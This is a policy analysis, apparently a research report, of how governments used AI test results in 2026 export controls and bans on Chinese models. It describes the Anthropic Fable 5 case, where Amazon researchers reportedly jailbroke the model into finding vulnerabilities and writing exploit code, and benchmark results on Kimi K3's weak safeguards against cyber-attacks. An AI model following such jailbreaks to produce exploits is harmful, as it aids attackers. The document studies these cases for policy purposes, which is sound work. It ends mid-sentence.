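BIS's own experts may not have had much say in the new rule. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, quotes BIS's announcement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The firm also questions whether BIS has authority to regulate computing power rentals, because BIS had earlier advised that export rules did not cover them.

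Officials therefore merely cite capability estimates in these decisions. They do so when they argue about whether a control works, and the same estimate can support either side. The News' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead* quotes a congressional advisory commission on China as finding that Chinese developers "innovate close to the frontier despite significant compute constraints". Opponents of the controls can emphasise "close to the frontier", while supporters can reply that the developers would be even closer without the constraints.

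### Restrictions on using foreign models

Export controls limit what a Chinese company can buy, but they do not stop Americans from using its models. The government needs other powers to do that, and tests of a model are more relevant to decisions about using those powers than to export controls.

In 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) dates the order to 24 July, whereas CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* gives 26 June. The order became public only in October. The department's main grounds were that DeepSeek stores users' data in China, where the law gives the government wide access to it. The department also cited research that had found serious flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app and, according to MeriTalk's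 *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*, warned of biased or harmful content.

None of these reports mentions a CAISI test among the grounds, although one would have strengthened the case. The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. If such a product runs entirely on American servers and sends nothing to China, the argument about data does not apply to it. CAISI found that agents based on one DeepSeek model were easy to hijack, which would be a better reason to remove products that use that model.

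A company has more chance to answer a test result under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) than under the Entity List. According to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG*, an interagency council recommends an order and notifies the company, which normally has 30 days to respond. After the order is issued, the company has 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. DeepSeek could have used the 30-day response period to point out, for example, that the testers had used an old version of its model.

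The Commerce Department could restrict private companies too, under its program for the security of information and communications technology. Just Security describes two precedents. In June 2024 the department banned products from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, because Russian law could compel it to help the intelligence services, regardless of the quality of its software. In January 2025 the department defined a category of technology for internet-connected cars and banned Chinese and Russian suppliers from providing it.

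Just Security proposes using the second method for AI, with test results determining which models and uses the ban would cover. Such a ban would probably survive a legal challenge better than one without evidence. But the same department would write the rule, run the tests and promote the competing American products.

Test methods can also become binding through contracts. NIST published voluntary guidance on protecting sensitive government information, and the Pentagon later required its contractors to follow it. If the government did the same with a standard for AI models, a supplier that failed the test would lose business even though NIST does not regulate suppliers.

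### What the House committees cited

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor. According to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), the companies said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility.

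In their foreword, the two Republican chairmen use evaluations to show that Chinese models are dangerously good at cyber-attacks. They cite NIST's finding that Zhipu's model was the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date. They also cite an unnamed American developer, which reported in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The committees' sources also included a September advisory from the NSA and two other security agencies.

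NIST ranked Zhipu's model against other open-weight models, while the comparison with Mythos Preview comes only from the American developer, which competes with Zhipu. The chairmen do not say which version NIST tested. In CAISI's July assessment, GLM-5.2 was still far behind Mythos Preview at software exploits. A newer Zhipu model may well have closed this gap by September, but the July result doesn't show that it did.

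The chairmen conclude that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity. They also say that Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release only five months before the developer's report. That implies a lag of about five months, within the four-to-seven-month range that UK AISI had already published for cyber skills. A five-month lag is alarming if the skill is breaking into banks, but it is not much shorter than six months.

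The committees also warn that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. Uren calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy" and points out that any AI system may have hidden flaws. He is right about accidental flaws, but a hostile government has more reason than most developers to hide one deliberately. The warning still creates a problem for anyone who relies on tests, because if failing a test raises suspicion of a model, passing it must lower that suspicion at least slightly. Anyone who discounts every good result because the test might have missed something should not treat bad results as decisive.

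The report makes 12 recommendations. They include banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists systematic evaluation of Chinese models among the recommendations. The bans would depend on where a model comes from, so a good evaluation result would not exempt it. The evaluations would be more useful to private companies, many of which could keep using Chinese models.

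At least one company is reconsidering its use of Chinese models for reasons unrelated to test results. Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing them out because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

Lower prices will keep other companies interested in Chinese models. The committees found that American models cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. The per-token gap overstates the saving for many customers, because one model may need more tokens than another to do the same work. In May, CAISI compared the cost of completed tasks and found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on most benchmarks but not all.

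### Selling American AI abroad

The American AI exports programme began with an executive order that Trump signed in July 2025, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications for particular foreign markets. The Commerce Secretary chooses among the proposals after consulting other departments, and the groups whose proposals are chosen can receive help such as government loans and diplomatic support.

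Each proposal must include measures to secure its models, but the order does not require a CAISI test. A good test result could be used as evidence that those measures work. A bad result might also be used as evidence, but the department receiving it would also be trying to sell the package.

Test reports are probably more useful to the programme as advertising. When a foreign ministry is choosing between suppliers, an American embassy could show it NIST's 2025 announcement that DeepSeek lagged behind American models. The ministry should ask which American models CAISI used for comparison, since DeepSeek V3.1 beat OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss on most of the benchmarks for which CAISI later gave scores. It should also ask for tests in its own language.

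Such advertising is in tension with the case for restrictions. The government tells foreign buyers that Chinese models are second-rate, while the House committees tell American companies that Chinese models are nearly as good as the best. Both claims can be true if they refer to different models or skills, but officials have a reason to cite whichever finding suits their audience.

### China's draft: a ranking as a legal trigger

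On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of controlled exports, 23 of them in AI. Unlike the American rules, the draft would give test results direct legal force. According to ChinaTalk (2026), it covers the weights and core technology of any model that was trained with at least 10^26 operations (the same figure as in the abandoned American rule), has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten in public evaluations of overall performance, specialised skills, number of requests, safety, training efficiency "or others".

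No Chinese model is known to have reached the first threshold, but ChinaTalk counts four above the second. Kimi K3 would have qualified under two conditions. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and took first place on a front-end coding leaderboard within a day of its release.

The draft has large exceptions. Technology that is already public would not need a licence, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), and neither would access through an app or website. Exports involving open-source AI could receive automatic licences. It is still a draft, and the government gave the public a month to comment, but companies already have to register before exporting these technologies.

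A developer can easily avoid the parameter threshold, for example by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. The ranking condition is harder to avoid, but it gives everyone involved a reason to influence those who do the ranking.

Developers normally want to rank as high as possible, but under the draft, one that hoped to license its technology abroad might prefer eleventh place to tenth. It could withhold its best version from the testers or offer to pay for a new category in which it would do badly. Another developer might want a high rank to impress investors and the Chinese government. A ranking company that sells services to both would face pressure to rank one lower and the other higher, for reasons largely unrelated to which model was better.

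The company could change which models rank in the top ten without changing any scores. Suppose a Chinese model is in eighth place behind seven American ones. If the company lists three of the American models at three settings each instead of one, and all six new entries outscore the Chinese model, it falls to 14th. If the company instead removes American models that only selected customers can use, a Chinese model in 12th place might rise into the top ten. Both choices are defensible in a ranking for ordinary readers, but under the draft they would also determine who needs a licence.

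Under the safety ranking, a Chinese model among the ten safest in the world would need an export licence, while a similar but less safe one might not. A developer could therefore make its model easier to export by weakening the safeguards, even though the Chinese Commerce Ministry says the controls are meant to prevent misuse. Perhaps the ministry wants to protect valuable safety technology from foreign competitors, but in that case it should control the technology itself, regardless of the model's rank.

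Foreign evaluations could also trigger the rule, because the draft counts them and doesn't name a particular ranking body. If CAISI published a ranking that placed a Chinese model ninth, that might help restrict the model's export from China. An American official who wanted to slow the spread of Chinese AI would then have a motive to praise the model, although wanting to sell American models would be a motive to criticize it.

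The long list of measures also gives the ministry a lot of discretion. If, say, four organisations ranked models on each of the five named measures, there would be 20 top-ten lists with up to 200 places, though many models would appear more than once. An official who wanted to control a particular model could probably find a list that included it and use the ranking as a pretext. The ministry could reduce this problem by naming the rankings it will use and fixing the method in advance. An absolute score would also be better than a rank, since a model's rank can change when a competitor releases a new one.

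The nearest American equivalent is Trump's voluntary scheme for "covered frontier models". The head of the NSA decides which models it covers, so nobody needs to lobby the people who run a leaderboard, but outsiders cannot check the decision.

### One finding, three policies

Officials can accept the same test finding and still draw different policy conclusions from it. In May 2026, CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model, was eight months behind the best American one. One official could conclude that export controls are working and should stay, another that America is far enough ahead to sell China more chips, and a third that nobody needs to worry about an inferior model. Each conclusion depends on an assumption that the test did not examine.

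The first official assumes that the controls caused the lag. CAISI's eight-month figure can't confirm this, because it doesn't show how far behind China would be without the controls. If China would be two months behind, the controls account for six months of the lag. If it would be eight months behind anyway, they have had no effect on it. The controls might even have shortened the lag from ten months to eight, if a shortage of chips pushed Chinese developers to find cheaper training methods that they would otherwise have missed.

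Mahmood (2026) makes the first kind of argument. In testimony to the House Select Committee, he described China as weak in capital, talent and semiconductors, and said it therefore had to compete by illegitimate means. He recommended that Congress do more to counter it. But if he is right about talent and capital, some of the lag would remain even if China could buy all the chips it wanted.

The amount of computing power that Chinese developers use is better evidence of the effect of chip export controls than how far their models lag behind American ones. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10^25 operations. If American developers use much more, and Chinese developers with more chips consistently build better models than those with fewer, it is more likely that the chip shortage matters. Because some chips are smuggled, a small lag might mean that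 the controls don't work, or that they would work if companies obeyed them.

The new rule on remote access could help show whether export controls matter. Some Chinese developers depended on chips rented abroad, while others had enough at home. If controls matter, the first group's models should fall behind the second's over the next year or two. Researchers should record this prediction now and name the companies, so that nobody can choose the comparison after seeing the results. A company may have stored up enough computing time to delay the effect, or may make up for lost chips by distilling American models, so one disappointing release would not settle the question.

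The second official needs evidence about the effects of selling more chips. Sales bring American companies revenue and may keep Chinese customers from switching to Chinese chips, but they also help Chinese developers train better models. The size of the lag shows how much of its lead the United States could lose, but not how quickly the sales would reduce it.

The third official judges a model by how far it trails instead of by what it can do, a mistake CNAS warns against. The House committees describe cyber-attacks on several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October. According to the public reports they cite, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This is a reason to take trailing models seriously, though it does not show that the attacker needed AI. An uplift study could help show whether the attacker did.

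| Policy | Assumption that the test does not examine | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep chip controls | China would trail by less without them | Developers that lose access to chips fall behind similar ones that do not | The two groups progress at the same rate |
| Loosen chip controls | Extra chips would help China less than the sales help America | Chinese developers gain little from more chips; Chinese chipmakers lose customers | Extra chips quickly lead to better Chinese models |
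| Ignore the model | A trailing model can't do serious harm | Attackers do no better with it than without it; few people use it | Attackers succeed more often with it; important systems depend on it |

A finding that Chinese models are strong can likewise be used to support different policies. After Kimi K3 came out, the Washington Examiner opinion article *China blows past America on AI* (July 2026) cited the model's strength in warning Congress not to hold back American developers. The House committees treated the strength of Chinese models as a reason to ban them from government systems. The two positions are compatible, since the government could support American open-weight models and avoid Chinese ones, but neither follows from a benchmark score alone.

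One way to tell whether an official is using a finding or only citing it is to ask what result would have changed the policy. If the official would keep the same controls whether China was three months behind or twelve, a more precise estimate of the lag would not affect the decision, which should be based on evidence about the controls themselves.

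## Export controls on American models: Anthropic's Fable and Mythos in June 2026

The clearest case of a test finding leading to an export restriction came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models. Amazon researchers had reported a way around the safeguards on one of them. The department's own evaluation institute, CAISI, seems to have tested that model too, but Amazon's finding prompted the restriction. The department lifted it 18 days later.

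### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyber-attacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

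Within days, researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the warning reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason not to exaggerate the problem.

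According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, the White House called Anthropic at about 1 pm Washington time on Friday, 12 June, and reportedly set a 90-minute deadline. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm, barring access by foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed online.

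Senior people on both sides held long calls over the weekend. On Monday, Anthropic's security researchers went to Washington and presented their safeguards to officials, including CAISI's director, Chris Fall. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic’s team met Trump officials to unwind the Fable export ban*, which relays reporting by Politico, gives the fullest account of these talks. The article also reports that nearly 80 technical experts and chief executives signed an open letter against the controls, arguing that a model must be able to find flaws to write secure code.

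### The letter and its legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. This letter restricted an American seller's product and stayed secret until Bloomberg obtained a copy, whereas an Entity List decision publicly names a foreign buyer.

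The letter required a licence to provide either model to any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement would last "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report. American citizens and permanent residents were exempt, but Anthropic's other foreign employees were not, and they may have included some of the people best able to fix the problem.

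Lutnick based the order on an "unacceptable risk" that a foreign military-intelligence service would use or obtain the models, HEAL Security reports. He did not explain how the models created this risk. The regulation he cited concerns a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but his order also covered civilians in Britain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this mismatch odd.

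Lutnick also cited a law that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked him whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and notified the public, as the law requires. Their letter contained 12 questions, and they requested answers by 26 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

The larger legal question is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. But Fable users receive only the model's answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

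The department could reply that foreign developers might distill the model, which would make access nearly as good as possession. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because of how the rules treat ordinary software. Giving a foreigner the version of a program that a computer runs is not a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from it.

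*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) offers the department a better argument. The rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyber-attack, might qualify. Rozenshtein considers the authority plausible on its face. But this argument supports a ban on particular answers better than a ban on all foreign use, which would also stop a student in Madrid from getting help with an essay. He also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, because such controls had not traditionally covered it.

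The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing that access to a model is not a release of its technology. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

### What Amazon's finding showed

The administration's case comes mainly from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. As Rozenshtein summarises it, officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable and called the export control a last resort.

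Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the finding. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, issued on the night of the withdrawal, said the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Thousands of hours of testing by the company, the US government, UK AISI and others had not produced a universal jailbreak. The statement did not mention the exploit code, which the company described on 30 June. This omission made the finding look less serious than it was, although the company may not yet have had all the details.

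By then Anthropic had compared Fable 5 with other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tried, including the older and much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. If these results are right, removing Fable 5 did not deprive attackers of any capability the Amazon researchers had demonstrated.

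Easy tasks cannot distinguish a strong model from a weak one. If Haiku 4.5 can write the exploit, Fable 5's success shows only that the jailbreak got past the safeguards on that task, not how much more the jailbreak could unlock. A more informative test would use the same jailbreak to request exploits that Mythos 5 can build and other models can't. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but neither the company nor the government has published such a test.

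The order also covered more than the finding justified. A way around Fable 5's safeguards is not a reason to restrict Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and which Anthropic was already giving only to selected partners. Lutnick may have worried about foreigners using the underlying model at all, but then the jailbreak was not his main reason for the order.

### What CAISI did

According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its capabilities. Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence on what happened. The reporting does not show whether CAISI had tried Amazon's technique before Lutnick sent his letter.

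The only public account of the institute's verdict comes from Anthropic, which says that CAISI researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* quotes "extraordinarily strong" as CAISI's own description, which makes Anthropic's wording look like a government finding. CAISI published no report on these tests, and officials had told it that month to stop publishing model assessments.

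If Anthropic's account is accurate, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had apparently prompted the order, which is awkward for the department. The testers may have tested the old safeguards only after 12 June, or nobody may have asked them. "Extraordinarily strong" is also too vague to support a decision either way. UK AISI's finding that experts broke GPT-5.5's safeguards after six hours of work is more useful, because an official can compare it with the next model's result.

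### Who decided

Lutnick signed the letters, and he later said publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Most other details of who decided come from unnamed sources. Transformer repeats Politico's list of the officials who took part in the early discussions:

- Lutnick
- Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent
- Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director
- Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of BIS
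- three White House aides, Will Scharf, Richard Walters and Walker Barrett

Fall is not on the list.

Bessent took Amazon's call although he does not oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Cairncross thought the Treasury was too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Transformer reports that Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, then pressed Commerce to restore access. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) credits both Lutnick and Bessent with calming the dispute. Anonymous officials often have reasons to flatter their superiors, so these accounts are probably more reliable about who took part than about who deserves credit.

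The same report says that on 27 June the Pentagon and the National Security Agency still had to clear Fable 5, though other agencies already had. The Pentagon was then defending lawsuits over its blacklisting of Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had publicly celebrated the export controls. Jack Shanahan, a former head of the Pentagon's AI centre, told Breaking Defense (2026) that the public could easily see the controls as political persecution. Giving the Pentagon a say in lifting the controls made that impression more likely, even if its technical concerns were genuine.

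### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of organisations and their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could check who was using it.

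Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June, in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government before adding more partners for Mythos 5, so officials kept some influence over who could use that model after the legal restriction ended.

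Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. The high block rate addresses the particular complaint well, but it is much weaker evidence that the classifier would stop jailbreaks nobody has found yet.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It is unclear whether Lutnick made any of this a condition, though in his letter of 26 June he mentioned a commitment to cooperate on standards and releases. The computing power would help CAISI, which has little money, but would also make it partly dependent on a company whose models it tests.

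### Reactions

Anthropic wanted Congress to give the government the power to block models, with a transparent process based on technical facts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for something similar days before the letter arrived.

Some critics thought Anthropic had invited the controls. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, argued that a company that keeps describing its product as dangerous should expect a government to believe it (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). This is a fair explanation of why officials were nervous, but it would be a bad rule, because companies could escape controls by keeping quiet about dangers.

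Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, found it absurd to deny the models to British users while supporting sales of advanced chips to China. The R Street Institute objected that nobody can enforce such a control properly, because people can sign up for cloud services without proving their nationality and easily disguise their location. Anthropic avoided this problem only by cutting off Americans too.

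### The comparison with GPT-5.6

OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly reopened Mythos 5, the company released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. The administration later approved a wider release. Transformer describes CAISI as peripheral to these decisions too.

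OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". OpenAI called the reviews unsustainable.

Asking a company to delay a launch is gentler than ordering it to withdraw a product, and it disrupts customers less, but a request is also harder to challenge. The letter Anthropic received cited legal provisions that a court could examine and members of Congress could ask about. OpenAI had formally agreed to wait, although refusing would have looked risky while Anthropic's models were offline.

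The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which is evidence against the theory that it restricted Anthropic purely out of spite. But it did not treat the two companies' existing products equally. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale although, by Anthropic's account, it could do everything in Amazon's demonstration. Officials were plausibly worried about cyber-attacks in general and more willing to use a harsh measure against a company they already disliked.

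### Giving test results a defined place

The table compares what happened in June with a procedure that would give the institute's findings a fixed role. The time limits are illustrative.

| Step | June 2026 | With a defined place for test results |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | None published beforehand | Published before any particular model is in dispute |
| Finding | Verbal evidence, according to Anthropic | CAISI writes down the version tested, the safeguards, the result and the comparison with other models |
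| Reply | A reported 90-minute deadline | Developer has 48 hours to answer, and restricts the risky function meanwhile |
| Decision | Secretary restricts both models without explaining the risk | Secretary decides, and gives written reasons for departing from the finding |
| Review | "Until further notice" | Restriction lapses after 14 days unless a new finding supports it |

The hardest part is deciding how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a restriction. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a scale that would grade a jailbreak by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. These criteria are sensible, but the companies have an interest in a lenient standard, so the government should set the threshold itself.

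Suppose CAISI has 100 exploit tasks, and the best unrestricted model solves 40. A rule might allow a restriction only if the jailbroken model solves at least 20 more. A jailbreak that got Fable 5 to do only what GPT-5.5 already does would fall well short of that threshold. CAISI would also need a fixed ceiling, because if five successive models each solved ten more tasks than the last, the best score would rise from 40 to 90 without triggering the rule.

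A right of reply would have let Anthropic present its comparison with other models before the shutdown. Hundreds of millions of people could have kept using Fable 5 in the meantime, because the service can send suspicious cyber requests to a weaker model. If Sacks is right that Anthropic had already refused to fix the problem, a written record would show it.

Lutnick partly reversed the order after 14 days anyway, so the review date would have mattered less in this case than it would if a government wanted to keep a control in place as leverage in another dispute.

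### Why ministers resist such rules

If an attack is already under way and a hospital's computers are failing, a minister who has to wait 48 hours will rightly ignore the procedure. The rules should allow an immediate restriction, followed by a written finding within a few days. Ministers may abuse this exception, but they would at least have to put their reasons in writing.

Ministers also know things that testers don't. An intelligence agency might have evidence that a foreign army is using a model, which could justify a restriction even if the model's scores are ordinary. A restriction also does harm that a test of the model doesn't measure, such as taking a useful tool away from people who defend banks. Unlike CAISI's testers, ministers answer to voters for how they weigh these things.

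Automatic restrictions would also be a mistake because most reported jailbreaks are probably minor. If officials received 100 reports in a year, two of them serious, and CAISI's test classified 90% of each kind correctly, it would flag about two serious jailbreaks and ten minor ones. About five in six automatic shutdowns would therefore be unnecessary.

Binding rules would also increase the pressure on the testers. If a score of 60 can take a product worth billions off the market, the company and its rivals will lobby over which tasks count, much as developers might lobby the ranking companies under China's draft export rules. The White House removed one CAISI director in April, when no such rule existed, which suggests the institute could not withstand much more pressure.

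These arguments are strong against letting a test score decide, but weaker against requiring a minister to read the finding and respond to it. Lutnick could still have restricted Fable 5 under the procedure in the table, but he would have had to explain why a jailbreak that exposed flaws other models could also find justified cutting off every foreigner's access.

Congress would also have to reconcile this procedure with the clause in the House bill that protects what developers give CAISI. That clause might not cover Amazon's report, which did not come from the developer, but it might cover results from CAISI's own tests of an unreleased model.

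## Judging a report that arrives with a trade threat: Kimi K3 in July 2026

On 23 July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. By 22 July, the US government had accused Moonshot of copying an American model and using restricted chips, and had threatened it with sanctions. The assessment is fairly good evidence about Kimi K3's skill at cyber-attacks but no evidence about either accusation.

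### From release to reply

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, at first only as a hosted service, and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington on the day of the release.

Officials were alarmed partly because of earlier test reports. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, including CAISI's figure of about eight months for DeepSeek. Kimi K3 then placed above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a text ranking by the evaluation company Arena, and American technology shares fell.

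By 22 July the White House had accused Moonshot of "industrial-scale" theft of intellectual property, Semafor reported. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable by training on its best outputs. He also said the company had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are subject to export controls (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). The Treasury threatened Moonshot with sanctions and a place on the Entity List. It can impose financial sanctions itself, but it needs other departments' votes to list a company.

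NIST posted the joint assessment at 8 am Washington time on 23 July. Commerce Secretary Lutnick promoted it in a post as evidence that Kimi K3 was still behind the leading American models. The Chinese government replied to the accusations on 27 July. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that month that Kimi K3 was better because the company had changed the model's architecture, not because of distillation.

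### What happened to Moonshot by December

By early December the US government had not publicly sanctioned Moonshot or put it on the Entity List. The Commerce Department added no one to the list until the Megaspeed decision four months later, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*.

The threat of listing was not very credible when the Treasury made it. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June the administration was delaying listings that an interagency panel had already approved, so Moonshot would have joined a queue of more than 100 companies.

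In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies over stolen AI technology, but not Moonshot. The Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) explains that the companies had links to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of stealing trade secrets. These were the first sanctions on Chinese entities under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). The government therefore cannot have used that law against Moonshot in the three months after the threat.

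In the Ding case, the State Department said that Ding's company had knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, a significant theft of trade secrets, and it could cite a criminal trial as evidence. Nobody has published comparable evidence against Moonshot. Distillation may also be harder to fit under that law, because trade secrets are kept confidential and a developer sells its model's answers to customers. Neither the evidence of theft nor the legal fit depends on how good the resulting model is at hacking.

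Moonshot did suffer from a general measure, the rule on remote access to chips that took effect on 19 November. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, describes Moonshot as particularly exposed because it rents its training compute, preferably abroad. The company expects that losing all overseas access would lengthen the gap between major releases from six months to a year or more. A person familiar with the company estimated that its next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to the middle of 2027.

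The loss of access is not yet certain. Data centres that were already supplying such computing power have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and BIS will consider each request separately, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The rule's effect on Moonshot does not depend on Kimi K3's test scores.

### What the institutes tested

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. One is ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 tasks, each based on a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. A model earns credit for each milestone, from triggering the flaw to taking control of the target.

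The other test uses a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt ends when the model has used 100 million tokens.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading American models | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% on average | 24.4% |
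| ExploitBench tasks in which the model took full control | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average | 0 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 | 11 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the two best | Not reported |

Kimi K3 took full control in none of the 41 tasks. Its score of 32.2% came from partial progress, so it does not mean that the model broke into a third of its targets. This difference matters to defenders because a half-finished exploit may crash a browser without giving the attacker control of it.

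In the network attack, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps over ten attempts. One attempt completed all 32 steps, so the other nine averaged about 15, or roughly half. The institutes did not publish the results of each attempt, which would show how much those nine varied.

The institutes also reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on the simulated network. They gave no count of refusals. They also made no comparison with American safeguards, since they had switched off the outside filters on the closed American models to measure their full capability. The finding therefore shows that Kimi K3's safeguards were weak on these tasks, but not whether they were weaker than those of other models.

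Washington was asking that week how far behind China now was, but the institutes did not estimate the lag in months. They placed the model on a chart of cyber skill over time, using only ExploitBench, and warned that its position was less certain than those of the other models.

### How much ten attempts can show

One success in ten suggests that Kimi K3 completes the network attack about 10% of the time, but the true rate could be much lower or higher. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for small samples, gives a range of plausible values. For k successes in n attempts, the 95% interval runs between the two values of

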